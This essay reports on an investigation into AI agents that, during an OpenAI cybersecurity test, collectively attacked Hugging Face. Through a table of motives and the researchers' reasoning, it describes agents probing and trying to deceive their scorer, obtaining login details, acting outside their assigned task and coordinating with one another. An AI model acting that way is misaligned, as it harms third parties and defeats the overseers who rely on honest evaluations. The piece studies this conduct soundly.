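In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents attacked the company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test at OpenAI. The agents were language models that could use software tools, and OpenAI had meant them to work separately. Two staff from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating, among other things, why the agents had attacked.

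METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) drew on more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of their actions and reasoning. This was far too much for three people to read, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. For 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for new participants, the model tagged every motive it detected:

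| Apparent motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about or gaining access to the program that would score their work | 97 |
| Finding a solution, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Obtaining shared resources or login details | 66 |
| Exploring whatever opportunities came up | 44 |
| Carrying out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software they were supposed to break into | 25 |
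| Helping the other agents | 21 |

At least 86 of the agents had both of the top two tags (97 + 89 − 100 = 86), so the tags alone can't show which motive mattered more. GPT-5.6 Sol also picked a primary motive for each agent, which was the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for roughly 30%. METR concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by understanding how the scorer worked rather than by stealing answers.

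Other evidence makes this conclusion more credible. Many agents were already convinced their tasks were impossible, in which case there would be no legitimate solution to steal. They had also worked out answers that would have earned them full marks. Yet they kept looking for ways to deceive the scorer, which makes little sense unless one ascribes a false belief to them. They thought the scorer would read their transcripts and reject an answer obtained in the wrong way, but OpenAI had set up no such check. METR could trace this belief to a published paper about the test, which is the kind of history Dennett requires before one ascribes a false belief.

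METR was much less sure of the numbers. Its researchers didn't have time to check the tags carefully, and they considered the two leading motives hard to tell apart, because an agent might want records of earlier attempts to learn about the scorer. A consistent error could make one motive look more common than it was. If 45 agents really cared most about the scorer and 45 about solutions or records, and GPT-5.6 Sol put a third of the second group in the first, it would have reported 60 and 30, about what METR found. All 100 agents also joined at the busiest time, so those that started the attack may have had different motives.

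Using GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts raised further doubts. METR found that the model made errors, showed poor judgement and often accepted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. About 5% of the agents in the attack also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR noticed no cases in which the model lied in its analysis, but wasn't confident that it would have detected them.

METR found that agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that what they were doing was outside their task, which is fairly direct evidence that they knew it. They rarely wrote about avoiding detection by people, but METR said that its searches could have missed clearer examples, and an agent may also have such a motive without writing it down.

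"The agents wanted to understand the scorer" therefore summarizes what many individual agents seem to have wanted, which List calls an aggregate attitude. It doesn't follow that every agent wanted this, or that the group had a goal of its own. But in the records, agents also assign work to one another and accept risks to their own tasks for the sake of the others, which is better evidence of a shared goal than the tags are.

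METR couldn't run the most informative test, because about 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had since shut down. With access to the model, METR's researchers could have put new agents in a harmless copy of the situation and told half of them that nobody would read their transcripts. If those agents had submitted their answers and stopped, while the others kept investigating the scorer, that would have been strong evidence that the false belief was causing the behaviour.
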